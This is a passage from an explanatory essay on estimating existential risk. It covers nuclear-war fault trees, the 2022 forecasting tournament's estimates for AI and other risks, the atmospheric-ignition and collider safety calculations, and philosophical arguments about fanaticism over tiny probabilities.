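Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find these versions implausible because a high extinction rate already requires our ancestors to have been extremely lucky, so it is odd to rule out the smaller luck of science arriving early. They add that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that culture can develop at very different speeds, but not that writing or science could have appeared in the first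 few thousand years.

Other researchers remain more worried about selection effects. Beard and colleagues report that David Manheim found significant uncertainty about what the historical record implies for natural pandemic risk, partly because of these effects. The disagreement matters more for some hazards than for others. Extinction rates of other mammal species are a fairly independent check, because our existence did not require those species to survive. The record of past pandemics is a less independent one, since we may well not be here to examine it if a pandemic had killed everyone.

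The problem is different for nuclear weapons because people who could keep records already existed in 1945. They could have predicted that a safe world was more likely than a dangerous one to reach 2026. On that view, eighty years of survival is ordinary, though weak, evidence of a lower risk. Someone who objects that we could not have observed our own extinction would not count those years as evidence. People who hold either view can still learn from near misses, since people survive to record them.

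### Near misses and chains of events

Beard and colleagues consider a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth. A century of records would have a 67% chance of containing no impact, and an analyst who looked only at impacts might think there was no danger. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a much better estimate.

Researchers can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe from smaller disasters if they know how quickly events become rarer as they become larger. That relationship is hard to establish for the largest events. Suppose one attack in ten with a biological weapon kills a thousand people. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack half as likely, about one attack in 640 would kill a billion. If every tenfold increase makes it a tenth as likely, about one in ten million would. A few small attacks could fit either assumption.

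Another approach is to divide the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the one before it, and multiply. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, did this in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) for a nuclear war that begins with a crisis over Cuba. In his analysis, some event must first threaten to cause a crisis and then cause one. Someone must then use a nuclear weapon, and that use must grow into full-scale war.

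Hellman counted three threatening events between 1960 and 2010, or 6% a year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on the work, lists them as the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. He put the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis at 33%, and the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. The published result, a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5% in Hellman's preliminary analysis, implies the same range for the final step. The lowest estimate is then:

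6% × 33% × 10% × 10% = 0.02% a year

| Crisis leads to use of a weapon | Use leads to full-scale war | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 39% |

Raising one factor from 10% to 50% multiplies the yearly risk by five. There is almost no historical evidence for choosing between the two values, since no crisis between nuclear powers has yet led to the use of a nuclear weapon. Even the first factor is uncertain, because three events in fifty years are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17% a year, and another historian might count different events.

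Hellman's estimate covers only one route to nuclear war, so the total risk should be higher. Beard and colleagues also note that Hellman openly selected evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. However, the estimate is for nuclear war, not extinction.

Hellman argues that even an estimate accurate to one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. A government could use it to determine whether deterrence fails once in a hundred years or once in a hundred million, which would call for very different policies.

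Engineers represent more complicated chains with a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. They multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen, and where any one event would be enough, they calculate the chance that at least one occurs. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses this method to model a war between the United States and Russia that starts when one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The median estimate was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Over a century, that range becomes 2% to near certainty. History is evidence against the top of the range, because at 7% a year the chance of sixty years without such a war would be only about 1%.

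Fault trees can give badly wrong estimates when one cause affects several steps. Suppose officers believe a false alarm one time in a hundred, and leaders respond to a believed alarm by launching one time in a hundred. If these mistakes are independent, a false alarm causes a war once in 10,000 times. But if both mistakes happen only during political crises, which cover a tenth of the time, and each then has a 10% chance, a false alarm causes a war once in 1,000 times. Bayesian networks can account for this because they record how the probability of each event depends on others, but they require many more probabilities, most of which an analyst would have to guess.

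Two teams can use the same model and reach very different answers. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over experiments that make influenza more dangerous. Both sides multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

No model can include a route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one team should write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters should estimate their likelihood and cost. The United States already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, each company estimates its losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, given the exact street corner and wind speed. The paper proposes using this approach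 for advanced AI, where many possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined. Writing scenarios can add dangers to the list, but a vivid story may also seem more probable than it is, which is one reason to keep the writers and underwriters apart.

### What experts and superforecasters believe

Many dangers have no useful record or model, so researchers ask people for their judgement. The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two.

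Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. Because the outcomes would not be known until 2100, it rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers and offered prizes for good explanations.

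The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the superforecasters' figures with Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the following century.

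| Cause | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | — | 3.3% |
| Natural hazards | 0.0043% | — | 0.01% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says Ord's estimate of total risk is 16 times as high as the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the disagreement, because Ord's figure covers a longer period and includes permanent disasters short of extinction. But the wider definition cannot easily explain why Ord's probability is 330 times the superforecasters' for engineered pathogens but about the same as theirs for nuclear war.

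The superforecasters' estimate of 0.0043% for natural hazards is about 1 in 1.8 million a year, well below the bounds from the fossil record. Their total estimate is about 0.013% a year, which is much higher than any of the bounds for the genus and more than a hundred times 1 in 870,000. Even the more sceptical group therefore thinks that nearly all of the danger comes from human activity.

The superforecasters' estimates for the separate risks add up to less than half of their estimate for the total. The total may include causes that the table leaves out. Medians also need not add up, because a different person may hold the median view on each question. Adding or multiplying survey medians can therefore give an answer that hardly anyone surveyed would accept.

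### Why months of debate did not close the gap

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, yet few changed their minds. The researchers say this would be puzzling if both sides had weighed the evidence impartially. They think people were partly looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no outcome will prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

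The format may also have contributed. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalls that most people's notes took effort to read and that feedback often took more than a week. Another doubts that comment threads suited such complex topics. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about existential risk. The experts who took part may therefore have been more worried than experts in general.

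Another finding casts doubt on estimates of tiny probabilities in particular. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when it asked for a percentage. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

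### How the forecasts have fared

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that individuals in neither group did better than simply assuming that things would stay the same or continue their current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

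Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

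The mistakes about AI do not show that the experts were right about extinction, because AI could advance faster than expected and still be safe. The institute also found no significant relationship between a person's accuracy on the resolved questions and their view of any long-term risk.

The superforecasters have a more limited reason to raise their estimates. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% overall, and at 1% if AI that can fully replace human labour arrives by 2070. Evidence that such AI will come sooner should raise the overall estimate, but even certainty that it will arrive by 2070 would only raise it to about 1%. Experts gave 6% on the same assumption, so most of the disagreement would remain.

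Nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are over several decades. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters were significantly less accurate when predicting more than twelve months ahead, and that prediction markets, where people bet on events, also become biased over longer periods. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written before the tournament, warned that slow feedback makes tournaments poorly suited to existential risk and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

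Even waiting until 2100 would provide little evidence about which group forecast extinction more accurately. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving and the experts gave it 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1, and after extinction nobody could compare the forecasts. Earlier events may not help much either. A comment on the tournament's results cites a finding that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed about 45 shorter-term indicators, so most of those predictions could come true without resolving their disagreement about extinction. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

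### Which methods deserve the most trust?

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard, from volcanoes to AI. Nearly half of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including all those on AI. The reviewers rated each method on its use of evidence, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it, and the practical value of its results.

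| Method | Use of evidence | Treatment of uncertainty | Ease of use | Practical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
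| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Beard and colleagues found no best method. The methods that use evidence best are also the hardest to apply. Large models of the climate or influenza, for example, exist only because scientists already understand those subjects well. They gave their lowest ratings to purely theoretical arguments such as the doomsday argument, which infers humanity's future from the assumption that we are probably not among the earliest people who will ever live. One version of the argument gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century, and another gives less than a 2.5% chance within about 5,100 years.

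For dangers without good models, the reviewers favour structured questioning of experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Careful questioning can change experts' answers considerably. When Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease whether a natural disease could kill a billion people, they tended to say this was impossible. He then asked what fundamental reason made it impossible and what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards, only one still considered it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health services would always stop the disease in time.

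The 2022 tournament, held after the review appeared, combined several of the techniques the review recommends. It produced better explanations of why people disagree but did not produce agreement. Beard and colleagues' criticism of bad practice is at least as important as their ratings. They found that researchers kept repeating weak or discredited estimates when better ones existed, and often left out how uncertain those estimates were.

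### Using a range of estimates

Two estimates are comparable only if they concern the same event over the same period. The superforecasters gave a 4% risk of a nuclear catastrophe and a 0.074% risk of extinction from nuclear war, which are compatible because they concern different events. Reporting confidence separately from probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, also helps. A scientist can be highly confident that the yearly risk from asteroids is tiny, while a 3% estimate for AI may be the midpoint of answers from people who have little confidence in them.

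Someone who needs a single number can average the estimates, but the result depends on the method. A person who thinks the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% are equally likely to be right should put the risk of extinction at 3.5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, gives 2.4%. Most of the 3.5% comes from the experts' estimate, so refining the superforecasters' estimate would hardly help. If they had said 0.1%, the average would still be about 3%. Whether the experts' estimate deserves half the weight or a tenth matters much more, because a tenth would lower the average to 1.5%.

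A decision often does not require a single number. The longest delay worth accepting, by the rule from the previous section, is the transition risk the delay removes divided by the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose that waiting would remove a 1% risk from a new technology other than AI, and that the technology would end all other existential risks once it was safely in use.

| Estimate of the other risks | Risk per year | Longest worthwhile delay |
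|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 78 years |
| Experts, 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | 13 years |
| Ord, one in six over a century | 0.18% | 5.5 years |

A five-year delay improves the chance of survival under all three estimates, so a government could choose it without deciding which one is right. A twenty-year delay makes sense only under the superforecasters' figures.

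## When can a calculation that shows a negligible risk be trusted?

For a few dangers, scientists can use known physics to calculate the probability that an experiment would destroy the world, instead of relying on surveys or humanity's record of survival. Sometimes the result is so small that it seems safe to ignore, but the chance of a mistake in the calculation can be far larger than the probability it gives.

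### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to judge whether the United States could build an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled what followed.

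Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from each fusion might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely and soon convinced the others. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates Oppenheimer's visit to July 1943, a year later than Bethe did.

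In August 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation that people can now read. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they assumed the most dangerous case, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary, which adds that only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat the air enough to be worrying. Even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres would fail to start the reaction, because electrons in the hot air would pass too much of their energy to light.

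The three physicists still allowed for a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The best-known figure for the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, not from their report. In 1959 she wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and no result from which one could be derived. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. According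 to Nautilus, it is doubtful how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. But as far as Kent could find, Compton never corrected the story. Later writers have also misquoted the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure.

Bethe's statements became firmer over the years. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". After the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe wrote that ignition was "simply impossible", and the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory agreed. The physicists were right that the atmosphere would not ignite, but that does not show how confident they should have been before the first test.

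### Castle Bravo

Less than nine years after that test, designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first bomb, badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought it would lie between 4 and 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

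The lithium in the fuel was 40% lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The designers had assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons from the explosion split it too, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. The fallout irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

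The two calculations had different aims. For the atmosphere, the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so a moderate error would probably not have changed their conclusion. For Castle Bravo, the designers wanted the most accurate prediction, and their range did not allow for a reaction they had wrongly dismissed. But exaggerating the danger from known reactions does not protect against an unknown one, a possibility the 1946 report had admitted.

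### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to include such mistakes in an estimate. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report that gives a probability of one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall chance also depends on what happens if it is not:

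P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of catastrophe as one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The total would still be one in a million if the report's figure were zero.

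A smaller calculated risk is hardly more reassuring if the argument behind it could be flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below one in 10^40 that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a disaster. If the argument behind that figure had even a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, the probability that it is flawed and a disaster occurs would almost certainly be much larger than the probability that it is sound and a disaster occurs.

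The table shows how the total changes when the report gives a risk of one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation behind a risk estimate. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

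Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Ord and colleagues therefore think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a simple calculation contains a mistake. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, and many mistakes don't change the conclusion.

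The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. An engineer who finds an error in the proof that a bridge is safe has not shown that the bridge will fall. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what this chance should be for a particle collider. The one-in-a-million total is therefore an illustration, but anyone who relies on the original one in a billion has to give reasons to believe that the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe if there is one are both very small.

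An error in the calculation could mean that the true risk is lower or higher than the report claims. If the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it could be higher by far more. Allowing for error matters much less when the stated risk is much larger. It might raise a stated risk of 10% to 10.001%, which would not change anyone's decision.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

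Physicists faced this problem when they built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, and later the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Both machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might cause one of three hypothetical disasters, which Bostrom would call hidden accidents. It could tip empty space into a state of lower energy, creating a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path. It could produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that turned ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had converted the whole planet. Or it could create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

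The main argument that particle colliders are safe is that similar collisions happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and have not destroyed them.

However, a cosmic ray hits matter that is standing still, so any strangelet it produced would move off at high speed and might pass harmlessly through the Moon. Two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet moving slowly enough to be captured. Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that hit one another in space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside newly formed stars, which they would destroy. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, so Dar and colleagues concluded that the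 risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year of operation.

One argument that a risk is negligible takes about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. That chance is more than a million times the risk the argument was supposed to rule out.

A selection effect weakens the evidence from the Earth's survival, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to get round this by considering when planets form. If natural catastrophes were common, they reasoned, most observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed relatively late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike at most once in a billion years.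 Ord and colleagues report that this limits the risk from colliders to less than one in a trillion a year. By 2005, RHIC had been running for five years with a safety argument that did not address the selection effect.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that this inference contains a basic error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that forms early. The Earth's late formation is evidence only if the same catastrophes would also have prevented planets from forming. That is plausible for a bubble that destroys everything in its path, but not for a strangelet that consumes an existing planet. For strangelets, distant stars provide better evidence, because people on Earth would still be alive to notice if one were destroyed.

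Giddings and Mangano's 2008 argument that black holes at the LHC would be safe has several parts, and it fails only if all of them fail. Several theories predict that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would already have come to rest inside the Earth, so we would know whether they were dangerous. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

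Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it should be the final word on the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that could kill 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe in that case would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a number that low, but nobody had a good argument for a higher one either.

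### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent asks how small a limit on the risk must be before it is reassuring. Over RHIC's planned ten years, Dar and colleagues' limit adds up to two in a hundred million. Multiplying by the six billion people then alive gives

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

The expected 120 deaths are the most the limit allows, not a prediction. The true risk could be zero, and Kent says it is if current theory is correct. But anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to accept a risk as large as the limit. Kent doubts the government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad.

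Alvaro de Rujula, one of the physicists who had calculated the limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But Kent calculates that applying Britain's radioactive waste standards of the time to everyone on Earth would require a yearly risk well below one in 10^15, which is two million times lower than the limit.

Kent also found plain errors in how physicists described their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their limit on the risk was two in a billion a year, which over that period adds up to a cumulative hazard of 1 and so would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues, who wrote a safety review for Brookhaven, based their limits on the survival of the Moon. Their first draft said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this after Kent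 objected.

Even their revised limits are less secure than they look, because they are based on a rate at which the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average during its lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. For 95% confidence, each limit would have to be three times higher. Kent's own paper also misstated one of these limits by a factor of two, and Kent corrected it only in 2015, twelve years later, after a reader queried the figures.

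### Would this block every experiment?

If any argument might be flawed, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues argue that because nobody can think of a way for a falling pencil to end the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

This reply is less convincing for a collider, because critics have described how running it could cause a catastrophe, but nobody has described how leaving it off could. However, Kent accepts that research has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that this chance may well be larger than one in 10^15. Cancelling an experiment is therefore not automatically safer.

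A critic could also invent a danger for almost any experiment and claim that the stakes are enormous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for acting on warnings about AI, replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. This answers the objection for AI but not for colliders. Kent thinks a universal ban is worth worrying about only when someone identifies a valuable activity that stricter standards would prevent. For RHIC, more theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could probably have lowered the upper limits on the risk a great deal.

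### Making a hidden flaw less dangerous

A second argument for safety can greatly lower the estimated risk if it is independent of the first. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if all the arguments available are flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so adding the second argument reduces the total risk from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if a tenth of the flaws come from an assumption that both arguments share, both fail together about once in 10,000 times, and the total risk is about one in ten million. Kent warns of such an overlap at RHIC, where the limits based on the Moon and stars relied partly on the same theory as the other arguments.

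Natural precedents are valuable because they can reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. If an unknown process made high-energy collisions dangerous, cosmic rays would probably have triggered it somewhere that astronomers could see. But a precedent has to resemble the experiment closely, and many technologies have none; for example, there are no natural mirror bacteria to observe.

Outside reviewers can find mistakes that the people running an experiment have missed or would prefer not to find. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams criticise each other's work. Kent had proposed something similar in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

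The reviewers need enough expertise to follow the physics and no stake in the result. When Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, Compton approved the experiment without asking the university's president. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes Compton's later explanation that the president could only have said no, because he had to consider the university's welfare. Reviewers who answer only for the possible harm also have a stake in the result, since they have as much reason to refuse an experiment as the physicists have to run it.

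A risk calculation may also be corrected too late to inform the decision that relied on it. Busza and colleagues corrected their review in response to Kent's criticism, but as Kent understands it, the US government had already authorised RHIC based partly on the original version. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected draft.

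## Should a tiny probability of total loss carry its full weight?

When Kent multiplied the limit on the risk from RHIC by the world's population, de Rujula called the calculation absurd. Hardly anyone would object to the same multiplication if the chance of disaster were one in ten. The dispute is about whether the calculation still makes sense when the probability is tiny and the possible loss is enormous.

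*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) retells the best-known example of where giving a tiny probability its full weight can lead, Bostrom's 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging". A stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost certain the stranger is lying. But if he allows one chance in a quadrillion that the promise is true, the offer is worth a thousand happy days on average, which is well worth ten livres. If Pascal is more sceptical than that, the stranger can promise more days.

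Pascal cannot easily escape by giving the promise a probability of exactly zero, because then no evidence could change his mind, even if the stranger took him to see the magic at work. He could keep refusing if the probability he assigned fell at least as fast as the promised reward grew, but expected value theory does not require this.

A later version, which Kosonen takes from Balfour, concerns human extinction. A stranger in a pub claims that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery that makes one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. The stranger adds that Pascal must spend every waking moment working out which of his actions is least likely to destroy humanity.

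Expected value works well for a hospital that faces thousands of similar claims, but it can be a poor guide even when a gamble is repeated many times. Kosonen imagines Satan offering humanity the same bet every fifty years until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Winning brings an unimaginably large number of happy planets, and each loss brings fifty years of agony for everyone. After 20 million bets, the chance of having won even once is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Each bet has a positive expected value, but accepting them all almost guarantees a billion years of agony.

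### The definition of fanaticism

Philosophers call the general view behind these verdicts fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it in roughly this way:

for every probability p > 0 and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that a chance p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain

By expected value, a probability p of gaining V is better than a certain gain of v whenever V is greater than v / p. For example, a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27 lives saves ten lives on average, so it is better than saving one person for certain. A large enough V exists for every p only if value has no upper limit, which would be true if every additional happy life made the world better by the same amount.

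*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also defines fanaticism about losses, as preferring a certain, very bad outcome to a tiny risk of something sufficiently worse, however good the likely outcome of taking the risk. Neither form of fanaticism sets a lower limit on the probability, so giving full weight to a one-in-a-million chance does not by itself make someone a fanatic in this sense.

### Ten thousand small steps

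The simplest argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades that each look sensible. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* presents a version by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. You have one year left to live, and the devil offers you a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead. If you lose, you die at once. After you accept, he keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the number of happy years by ten and your chance of getting them by 0.999.

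| Offers accepted | Chance of the prize | Happy years if you win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 10 billion |
| 100 | 90% | 10^100 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10^1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 10^10,000 |
| 50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 | 10^50,000 |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But someone who accepts 10,000 trades will almost certainly die immediately, having passed up a 99% chance of ten billion happy years.

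The argument's two premises are that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risk has one of three unwelcome implications.

A reckless theory counts every trade in the series as an improvement, which implies giving up a sure good for almost no chance of a greater one. This implication is called fanaticism. A timid theory rejects a trade at some point, which implies that no prize, however vast, would make up for losing a thousandth of one's chance of winning. The third choice is to accept every trade as an improvement but deny that the last gamble is better than the first. Such preferences are not transitive and can be circular. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each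 exchange and end up with what they had at the start.

Each of these positions has defenders, but rejecting fanaticism because it is counterintuitive is harder than it looked. The alternatives are counterintuitive too.

### Lives on a distant planet

Wilkinson also questions the intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly in many settings. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reasons to distrust the feeling that a 1% risk can be ignored, but they are weaker evidence about a probability of one in a googol, where nobody has shown whether the mistake is ignoring the risk or giving it full weight.

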